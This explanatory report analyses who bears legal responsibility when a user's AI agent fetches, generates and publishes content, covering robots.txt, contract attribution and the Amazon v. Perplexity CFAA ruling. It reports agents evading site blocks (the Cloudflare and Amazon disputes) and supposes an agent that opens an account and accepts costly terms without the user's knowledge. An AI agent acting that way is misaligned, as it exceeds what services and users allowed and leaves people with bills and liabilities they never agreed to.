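# Who is responsible when a user's AI agent makes another service generate or publish content?

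## What happens when an agent sets another service to work?

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, calling other programs or posting, to carry out a person's request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or given major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Some agents come as whole browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet. Chrome and Edge are also adding agentic features, according to the security paper *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026).

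Agents act on websites and applications that other companies run, so one request can involve several businesses. The result may infringe a copyright, run up a bill or damage somebody's reputation, and it is largely unsettled who is responsible. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted in August 2026 that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for AI agents, when it ruled on a preliminary injunction in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

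### A running example

Suppose a user reads a news article about a hygiene inspection at a local restaurant and wants to share it on a personal blog. The job takes five steps.

1. The user pastes the link into an agent and types "post an illustrated summary of this on my blog".
2. The agent requests the page from the news site and receives the text of the article.
3. The agent sends that text, with instructions, to an outside generator, a service that writes and draws on demand.
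4. The generator runs its models and returns a summary and a picture.
5. The agent posts both on the blog, and the company that hosts the blog shows them to anyone who visits.

The user is the person or organisation whose request the agent carries out. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, and it often gets the agent's language model from another company, the model supplier. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models.

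The news site, the generator and the blog host are all target services, meaning services that someone else runs and on which the agent acts. The generator and the blog host normally have a customer with an account, while the news site may have only a visitor. The rights holder, who could be the newspaper or a freelance writer, owns the copyright in the article. The post also affects people who had no part in making it, especially the restaurant's owner.

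One company can fill several of these roles or share a role with others. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's Breeze lets business customers set up their own agents from templates, using models that OpenAI supplies. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business customer, in which neither fully controls or can see the other's contribution. Melcher, Culp and Harned, lawyers advising developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, write that the division of liability among developers, platforms and users "remains unresolved".

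### Three effects to judge

A different party may have to answer for each effect of the five steps, so it helps to keep the effects apart.

The summary, and perhaps the picture, may be a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, an adaptation or, in some cases, a summary. In the May 2025 pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office says that model outputs that replicate or closely resemble protected works likely infringe the right of reproduction and, to the extent that they adapt the originals, the right to prepare derivative works. Its examples include near-exact film stills, copyrightable characters and text from news stories. The picture in step 4 could therefore lead to a claim from someone with no connection to the article, such as a studio whose cartoon character appears on the restaurant's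 wall.

The steps also use computing power that someone has to pay for. The news site serves a page, the generator runs large models, and the blog host stores and delivers the post. Whoever holds the generator account pays for step 4, unless the generator is free to use, in which case its operator pays. A user may have little idea how much work a one-sentence instruction sets off. According to the Copyright Office, OpenAI's Deep Research can run for five to thirty minutes on one question, repeatedly searching, copying and analysing sources. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either gave users no monitoring of their usage or only notified them once they hit a rate limit, a cap on how much one client may request in a given time.

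Step 5 is a publication. Suppose the article reported that inspectors had issued a warning, but the summary says they closed the kitchen. The restaurant's owner now has a grievance unrelated to copyright, and it would be just as strong if the newspaper had licensed the summary.

### Fetching, crawling and retrieval

Step 2 is a user-triggered fetch, a page request made because a user has just asked for something. It differs from crawling, which is the routine collection of pages to build a search index or a training set. Google defines a crawler as a program that automatically discovers and scans websites, and says a fetcher typically makes a single request on behalf of a user.

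The distinction matters in practice because of robots.txt, a file in which a site tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. The file can't block anyone, so its effect depends on whether each visitor's operator chooses to follow it. Google's common crawlers always respect it for automatic crawls, but its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it because a user requested the fetch. OpenAI runs GPTBot to gather possible training material, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User to act when someone asks ChatGPT a question. It warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity has a similar policy for its own user-triggered fetcher. Anthropic says that all three of its bots honour the file, including Claude-User, which fetches pages when a user asks Claude something. If the news site's robots.txt disallowed all automated visitors,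 the same user request would stop at step 2 with Claude-User but might go ahead with ChatGPT-User.

Google's description of a single request fits well when a user pastes a link. It fits less well when the user gives a broad instruction and the agent opens dozens of pages to carry it out. Yet Google's list of user-triggered fetchers includes Google-Agent, which navigates websites and performs actions for agents that run on Google's servers. A site can therefore infer little about how much traffic to expect from the label "user-triggered", which describes why the traffic started.

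Using fetched text to answer a question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to a language model, which can draw on them even if they weren't in its training data. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks Claude which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes several search queries, and the system sends them to an outside search engine, Brave Search. The system then retrieves the full text of the top results and gives it to Claude as added context for its answer.

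RAG typically takes one of two forms. A developer can copy material into a database in advance, or the system can retrieve it from an outside source when the question arrives, as in step 2. The paper that introduced RAG took the first approach, using a downloaded copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word chunks. The Office considers that both involve reproducing copyrighted works. Copies made the second way may be short-lived, although many chat systems keep a conversation history that may include the retrieved text. On this view, the example involves copies of the article before anyone writes a summary, and who made those copies is a separate question from who made the summary.

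### Four routes to the target service

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says that the details of how an AI tool operates will be essential to determining liability risk. Four arrangements between an agent and another service are common, and a single job can combine them.

Some agents, such as Comet and browser extensions like Claude for Chrome, **work in the user's own browser**. The software around the language model sends it the page, either as a screenshot or as text in which each button and link is numbered. The model returns an action, such as a click on element 1582 or on a point on the screen. The software performs the action, and the cycle repeats with the changed page. According to the Ninth Circuit's description, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, Comet's Assistant sends screenshots from the user's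 computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

The request to the news site nonetheless leaves from the user's machine. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that traffic from local agents comes from residential networks and often carries the generic identification of an ordinary Chromium-based browser, so neither the address nor the browser's name reveals the agent. A local agent can also use whatever the user has logged in to. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) mentions stored credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts. In the example, that could include a paid subscription to the newspaper in step 2 and the blog account in step 5. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes some local agents that instead open a fresh browser on the user's machine, without the saved logins.

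**A browser on the agent provider's servers.** ChatGPT Agent uses a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI. Google's and Anthropic's hosted browsers visit sites under the names Google-Agent and Claude-Agent. The news site now receives a request from the provider's network. The browser starts without the user's logins, though some products let the user enter them during a session and save them for later ones. A provider that wants sites to recognise its agent can publish its network addresses or sign each request cryptographically. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 7 of the 30 agents published stable identifying details and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

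**The agent can call a programming interface with a key.** A programming interface, or API, accepts requests directly from other software. The key is a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The agent probably reaches the generator in steps 3 and 4 this way. If the key belongs to the agent provider, the generator may have a record of one large customer and none of the user. If it belongs to the user, the user has the account and gets the bill.

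Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data, which 20 of the 30 indexed agents supported. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes a chain that can include a user, a host application, clients, servers, the authorization servers that grant access, and the databases or services behind them. Tabata also notes that agents may keep operating long after the initial interaction by using refresh tokens, credentials that let software renew its access. The permission a user gave when connecting the blog could therefore still cover a post next month.

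**One agent asking another.** The user's agent hands the whole job of summarising and drawing to a second agent that another company runs. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for this, the second agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to reach it, accepts a task, reports progress and returns an "artifact", here the summary and picture. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the standard treats the second agent as opaque, which means the first gets no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. The second agent may also call other services. If it copied a photograph to make the picture, the user's agent would receive the finished picture but no record of the photograph unless the second agent reported it. At the end of 2025, only 6 of the 30 indexed agents supported A2A, and all 6 were business platforms, but Ghumare counted more than 150 supporting organisations by August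 2026.

### The facts that matter for responsibility

Responsibility may depend partly on how specific the user's instruction was. In the example, the user named one article, one kind of output and one blog. An instruction such as "Post something interesting about local restaurants every week" would leave nearly everything to the software. Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a legal blog post, draws three considerations from earlier US cases: how closely the human defined the objective, whether the system was general-purpose or built to produce the outcome that triggers liability, and whether events followed ordinary use or a path the intermediary engineered. This is one commentator's reading, and no court has adopted it as a test.

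Responsibility also depends on who chose the source and the service. The user picked the article but probably not the generator, which the agent may have selected from a list or the provider may have fixed in advance. If the user had made a vaguer request, a search engine that the provider selected would have strongly influenced which newspaper's work the agent copied.

How an agent reaches another service largely determines whose machine sends the request and whose account it uses. The machine and the account can belong to different people. For example, an agent on the provider's server can post through the user's blog account, and an agent on the user's laptop can request images with the provider's API key.

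The last fact is who could have stopped the job, and when. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 agents, and none for four that run autonomously. Browser agents tended to ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, so they might publish a blog post that no one had read. Comet and the agent from Browser Use gave users no way to intervene during a run. These findings come from public documentation up to the end of 2025; the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. The news site could also have refused the request, the generator could have filtered the prompt or the output, and the blog host can still take the post down.

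### Direct and secondary liability

An AI agent is software and cannot pay damages, so any claim must be made against a person or company, on the basis of either direct or secondary liability. A person or company is directly liable for a wrong it commits itself, and secondarily liable for someone else's wrong that it induced, helped or controlled.

US copyright law recognises two kinds of secondary liability, and *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned the contributory kind. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A rights holder can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as some file-sharing companies did by marketing their software for infringement,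 or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The maker of the Betamax video recorder escaped liability in 1984 because people could also use it to tape a programme and watch it later.

Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The law firm Goodwin notes in *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) that vicarious and direct liability both remain available after *Cox*.

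Secondary liability requires that somebody committed the wrong directly. If the summary infringes and the user counts as the person who copied the article, the rights holder can hold the agent provider or the generator liable only by proving encouragement, a service tailored to infringement, or profit combined with control. If the generator counts as the one who copied, the rights holder can sue it directly without proving any of these. Who did the copying in the five steps is open to argument, because the user gave the order, the provider's software worked out how to carry it out, and the generator's machines produced the text.

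## Whose permission does an agent need, and can it accept terms for its user?

An agent may need permission from three parties. The user decides what the agent may do on their behalf. Each target service decides who may use its system, and on what terms. The rights holder decides who may copy or adapt the work, except where the law allows copying without permission, as with fair use in the United States. It helps to establish who agreed to what before working out who entered a site or made a copy, because a website that agreed to the visit, or a writer who agreed to the copy, has little to sue over.

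### Three permissions

In the restaurant example, the user gave the agent permission to post in their name by typing the instruction and connecting the blog account. But users can only grant permissions they hold themselves. For example, a newspaper subscription lets the user read the article, but the newspaper may still object to software that logs in with the subscriber's password. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users voluntarily gave that party their login details. Amazon's suit against Perplexity tests how far that reasoning extends to AI agents.

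If the news site allows automated visitors, the agent may fetch the page, but that permission doesn't include a licence to adapt the article. If a freelancer wrote the article and sold the newspaper only the right to publish it, the newspaper can't license an adaptation. The generator can't either, regardless of its terms on who owns the output.

Conversely, if the freelancer emails the user to say "go ahead, summarise it", the news site can still block the agent, and the blog host can still ban automated posts. (The user could then ask the freelancer for the text and skip step 2.) Melcher and colleagues advise developers to get the user's authorisation before entering a password-protected account, follow the site's robots.txt and rate limits, and seek a licence where the agent needs content for commercial purposes. They add that some platforms may challenge an agent's access even when its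 user has authorised it.

### Clicking "I agree" and merely visiting

Services usually state what they permit in their terms of service. On a sign-up page, the visitor accepts the terms by ticking a box or pressing a button. Elsewhere, the service posts the terms, often behind a link at the foot of the page, and declares that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Lawyers call this "browsewrap", and it is less likely to bind the visitor. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, online terms are quite often unenforceable, sometimes because the browsewrap was too hidden or because a clause was unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Even a click binds the visitor only if they had notice of the terms and assented to them.

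The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. In one example from its drafters' comments, a person who enters a website without identifying themselves or agreeing to anything may have no legal relationship with its owner. But if the person sees a notice limiting the information to personal use, clicks "agree" and downloads it, they should have to respect that limit, as long as clicking was the only way to get access.

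On that reasoning, fetching an open news article probably creates no contract. The generator and the blog host are different because somebody clicked to open those accounts. The user probably accepted the blog host's terms long ago, but the agent may have accepted the generator's terms during the job.

### Can an agent's click bind its user?

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to initiate an action, or respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. Proskauer thinks today's AI agents arguably qualify. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts the same rule in that state. According to the drafters' comments,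 the intention to contract comes from the programming and use of the machine, so nobody has to intend the contract at the moment it is formed.

Section 14 does little more than remove an objection. Ordinary contract law still decides whether these two programs made a contract and what its terms are. Whom the contract binds depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which the drafters regarded as a tool. In the comments' example, an owner programs a computer to order goods when stock information falls within set parameters, and the computer's orders count as the owner's.

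Federal law has a similar rule with the same gap. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the test for attribution to other law. States that adopt UETA can apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rule, so the federal provision matters most in New York, whose electronic signature law has no express rule on electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

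Then there are mistakes. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and receives 101 two-packs. Section 10 of UETA offers some relief for errors in transmission between the parties:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation step, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.
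- An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo it if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.
- In all other cases the contract and the general law of mistake apply.

The individual's right to undo a mistake doesn't cover the dog-food buyer, because the comments limit it to errors made by a human, and here the buyer's software made the error. Without an agreed confirmation step, the buyer is left with the general law of mistake. Anyone buying content would have a further problem, because the comments treat mere access to information as a benefit that can rule out undoing the deal. A user who has already read the generator's summary may therefore be unable to undo the purchase.

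### The United Nations model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that works on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and that December the General Assembly recommended it to all states. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a detailed guide.

Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA in that a lack of human review is not by itself a reason to deny a contract validity. Article 7 goes further on attribution. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively by factors such as who deployed the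 system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not know about each operation.

UNCITRAL's drafters had in mind systems that other companies run and the contracting parties barely control, as is the case with most AI agents. They also separated attribution from liability. Article 7 determines which person an output is attributed to, leaves the consequences to other law, and does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

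Article 8, which is optional, covers unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it. Under article 10, a party can't excuse breaking a legal rule merely by pointing out that it used an automated system.

Other bodies are building on this model law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a text meant to help Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for contracts between businesses, but the institute has not yet approved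 them.

### Terms the user never saw

Suppose that in step 3 the agent has no generator account. It opens one in the user's name and clicks "I agree". The terms include a monthly fee that starts after a week and a promise to reimburse the generator if anyone sues over the picture. The user sees a finished blog post and doesn't know the account exists.

The generator has a good initial case under the statutes. Section 14 of UETA expressly covers terms that nobody reviewed. The factors in UNCITRAL's guide also point towards the user, who set the agent to work and benefited from the post. There is also a practical argument that no service could safely deal with an agent if users could disown any click they hadn't watched.

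The user's best argument is that the agent's actions should not be attributed to them. The stock-ordering computer in the UETA comments followed parameters its owner had chosen. Our user asked for a blog post and set no parameters for opening accounts, probably because it never occurred to them that the agent would open any. Proskauer notes that the comments seem to assume that the person who programs a tool and the person who uses it want much the same thing. But a developer could build an agent to favour a commercial partner. If the agent chose this generator because the agent's provider had a deal with it, the user's intention is harder to find in the programming. Still, the comments also state a general rule that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results, so a user is unlikely to avoid responsibility just by complaining that the tool misbehaved.

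It is even less clear what the user knew, since the agent may have processed all the terms without the user reading any of them. Contract law often depends on a party's knowledge or intention. UNCITRAL's drafters considered adding guidance on how to determine these when software acts alone, but decided to leave it to judges.

There is little case law on agents, so any prediction is tentative, but ordinary terms seem likely to bind the user, while surprising ones are open to challenge. Any user would expect a generator to have rules about acceptable images. The fee and the reimbursement promise are more vulnerable to arguments about notice, mistake or unconscionability. Article 8 might help in a state that enacted it, but the user would have to show that the generator's operator knew or should have known of the surprise, which is difficult if the agent looked like any other customer.

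A user who loses may try to recover the money from the agent provider. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims arising from their use of the devices. So the user may well bear the cost, unless those terms are unenforceable. If the agent instead reached the generator through the provider's own account, the provider accepted the generator's terms, and the user probably has no contract with the generator.

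Not being bound by a service's terms can be a disadvantage, because the terms also contain the service's permission. Melcher and colleagues warn that if an agent can't bind its user, the platform may try to remove the agent and may hold its developer directly liable for unauthorised access. They recommend that agents pause and show the terms to the user, or at least log what they accept and present the log afterwards.

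### What robots.txt asks, and who listens

An agent that fetches an open article doesn't have to click "I agree", and the closest thing to a stated permission is usually the site's robots.txt file. In its simplest form, the file has one line naming an automated visitor and another listing what that visitor should not access. For example, "User-agent: ClaudeBot" followed by "Disallow: /" is a request that Anthropic's training crawler stay off the whole site. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* notes that the convention is about three decades old and became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. Robots.txt remains a request, and a US court has held, on a motion to dismiss, that it is not an access control.

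Of the four companies, only Anthropic promises to obey robots.txt when a user has asked for the fetch. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all say the file may not apply because a user made the request. Perplexity's documentation, as quoted in Can AI See It's bot catalogue entry *Perplexity-User*, is worded almost exactly like Google's. Anthropic's promise covers Claude-User but not its hosted browser, Claude-Agent, which Anthropic deals with on a separate page.

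Anthropic also says its bots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to tell people from software. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation once applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User along with the company's other bots, and that OpenAI later removed that wording.

In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it in robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. The figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey robots.txt, so the figure measures how often the file fails to stop a fetch, not how often operators break promises.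 More sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other AI fetcher of its kind. Only 9% of the European sites disallow Claude-User, the one whose operator says it would comply.

### Cloudflare's accusation and Perplexity's reply

This disagreement became a public dispute in August 2025. Cloudflare delivers and protects websites, and sells tools for blocking bots. In a post on its blog, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused Perplexity of reaching pages through an undeclared crawler.

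Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their content after they disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots at the network level. To test this, Cloudflare set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed, asked all bots to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to an undeclared Perplexity crawler, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared one, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when robots.txt allowed the visit but the site showed it a block page.

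Perplexity answered in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that an assistant serving a person's immediate needs is different from a bot that indexes the web. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes its central claim, that such agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use it immediately to answer. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, Perplexity also disputed the numbers, suggesting that Cloudflare had wrongly counted traffic from BrowserBase, an outside browser service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, as Perplexity's own.

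Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* argued that Perplexity's reply reframed the core accusation without disputing it. Daring Fireball (2025) pointed to the ChatGPT result, which the reply did not address and which makes it hard to argue that Cloudflare didn't understand how modern assistants work.

Cloudflare's test can't show that Perplexity was crawling in the ordinary sense, because Cloudflare's staff typed a question each time and the page requests may have been the user-triggered fetches that Perplexity described. But the distinction between crawling and user-triggered fetches is a better defense for ignoring robots.txt than for bypassing the network blocks. Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity-User, the bot that serves users' requests, by name, so they had refused user-triggered fetches too. The two companies' accounts of the volume of undeclared traffic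 conflict, and neither published enough to settle the question.

### Is an agent more like a browser or a crawler?

According to Fast Company Middle East, Perplexity believes its agents should be able to access anything their human operator could. This amounts to treating the agent as a browser. When someone opens an article in Chrome, Chrome doesn't check robots.txt, and nobody expects it to. By that reasoning, an agent shouldn't have to check it either when the same person asks it to open the article. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers includes Read Aloud, which fetches a page and reads it to the person who asked. It would be odd if a robots.txt rule meant to keep out search engines also stopped someone from listening to the news.

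One objection is that a browser shows a person the whole page, including adverts and subscription offers. The agent in the restaurant example takes the text, and the blog's readers may never visit the newspaper. The comparison also assumes that the user chose the page. A user who pastes a link has done so, but an agent told to find something interesting about local restaurants chooses its own pages, much as a crawler does.

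The case for treating a user-triggered fetcher as a crawler is that a company operates it for its own product, often from its own servers, and sends millions of requests a day. Sites use robots.txt so that they don't have to negotiate with every such operator. Corral and colleagues' rules for well-behaved bots include honest identification, for instance through signed requests, and obedience to robots.txt. They make no exception for bots that serve a person directly, and they list voice assistants among the possible purposes of a bot. Anthropic's policy suggests that a user-triggered fetcher can operate under such a rule.

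Defenders of the browser view can answer that the millions of requests come from millions of people asking separate questions, and that a popular browser would produce a large total too. They can add that many site owners wrote their blanket bans with search or training crawlers in mind, and may have had no opinion about a reader's assistant. Also, if Claude obeys such a ban, a user who pastes in a link may get nothing back from a page they could have opened themselves.

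The browser comparison seems right when a person asks for one page they have chosen, but it gets weaker as the software does more of the choosing. Even in its strongest form, it proves less than Perplexity needs, because people using browsers have no general right to enter a site that has turned them away. An agent that resembles a browser therefore still lacks the service's permission once the service has refused. The comparison also doesn't give anyone the freelancer's permission to adapt the article.

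### Signals about use

Site owners can use robots.txt to ask visitors not to fetch a page, but it gives them no standard way to allow reading while asking visitors not to train AI on the page. The AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing signals that would let site owners express such preferences.

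The work is still in draft, but on 30 October 2026 Anthropic began recognising a machine-readable "no AI training" signal that follows a draft based on the group's work. It is introducing this gradually across its services and warns that its interpretation of the signal may change as the standards develop. If a site's robots.txt has a rule for ClaudeBot, Anthropic follows that rule over the general signal.

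The signal that Anthropic now recognises would not affect the restaurant job, because the agent would use the article for one summary, not for training. A newspaper that objects to such summaries would have to disallow Claude-User altogether, which would also stop Claude from fetching the article for a reader who only wanted a paragraph explained.

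## When an agent enters a website, who has entered it?

A service that has refused an agent access may try to enforce that refusal under computer intrusion laws. Those laws apply to whoever entered the computer. With an AI agent, that could be the user, the agent provider or both. Amazon's suit against Perplexity led to the first decision on this question by a US federal appeals court. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had entered its site, because the user had. The ruling is preliminary and depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product.

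### Amazon's objection to Comet

Comet's Assistant can search Amazon.com, compare products and buy one. If the user has logged in, it does this inside their password-protected account. Perplexity, as quoted by Digital Commerce 360, says the login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers.

Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself. Browsers send each site a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software making the request. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store.

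PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to evade it. Amazon raised the matter twice in September with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. On 31 October Amazon's lawyer sent Srinivas a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), telling Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude into Amazon's e-commerce websites".

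Amazon sued Perplexity a few days later. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of disguising automated activity as human browsing and of creating security risks for customers' data. Perplexity publicly replied that Amazon wanted to stop people from using their own assistants to shop.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that about a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges put the order on hold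 during the appeal.

### What Amazon had to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It is a criminal statute, but it also allows victims to sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to show, namely that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation it had
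- thereby obtained information
- from a protected computer
- and caused at least $5,000 of loss in total within one year.

"Protected computers" include any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every commercial web server.

Judge Chesney's ruling had concentrated on the second element, authorisation, but the appeal depended on the first, access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system, or a part of one such as a file or folder. Perplexity argued that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's, and that any intention to enter password-protected pages was the user's, who had asked for the purchase.

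Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's work inside those pages, so they were hardly passive. *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2025) summarises an earlier form of the argument, which was that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the traffic passes through a user's computer. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law in its appeal brief.

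### Why the panel pointed to the user

Judge Milan Smith's 4 August opinion for a three-judge panel starts from how the messages travel, which the law firm WSGR describes. Only the user's browser requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive the Assistant's screenshots and send back operations, which the Assistant performs in that browser, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon could hardly dispute this, because its own expert had conceded that there were no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

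The panel then considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses a computer. The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

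Federal law defines "whoever" to include companies, so Perplexity can be the one who accesses a computer even though the Assistant can't. Calling the Assistant a tool therefore doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity was using it. The panel found that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, which would be consistent with the two of them using it together.

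Stockopedia reports that Judge Eric Tung, another member of the panel, had suggested a different analogy at the hearing in June: the user might be handing Perplexity the key, and Perplexity then goes in. He remarked that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy". On the view the panel adopted, Perplexity is more like someone who stays outside the shop and tells the customer by telephone which aisle to walk down. This describes the route of the messages well, but it is less accurate about who decides what happens in the shop, since Perplexity's servers choose the individual clicks and the customer may not be watching.

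The panel had a second reason for resolving the doubt in Perplexity's favour. Under the rule of lenity, courts interpret a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA's wording is the same in criminal and civil cases, so the rule also protects defendants in civil suits. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, the panel reasoned, prosecutors might be able to charge ordinary users with helping it. The panel thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that result from a law against hacking.

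Amazon also fell short on the other requirements for an injunction. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the panel thought Amazon had only weak evidence of irreparable harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the panel thought users would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. Amazon also offered only limited evidence of security risks. The panel therefore vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the trial court.

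### *Power Ventures* and *BrandTotal*

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a closely similar case that Facebook had won in 2016. Power and Perplexity both had the users' consent, but Facebook and Amazon had told them to stay out.

But according to Ropes & Gray, the court in *Power Ventures* dealt mainly with authorisation and assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. Cooley explains that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The panel could therefore distinguish *Power Ventures* without disagreeing with it. A platform can still revoke permission, but under the CFAA this helps only against someone who has accessed the platform.

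*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) helped Perplexity more. BrandTotal distributed a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. A federal trial court in California found that the extension did not access or communicate with Meta's servers. The panel acknowledged that Comet's Assistant does more than collect data passively, since it moves around the site and can place orders. Comet falls between the two cases, and the panel treated the absence of direct contact between the companies' servers as decisive.

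### California's broader statute

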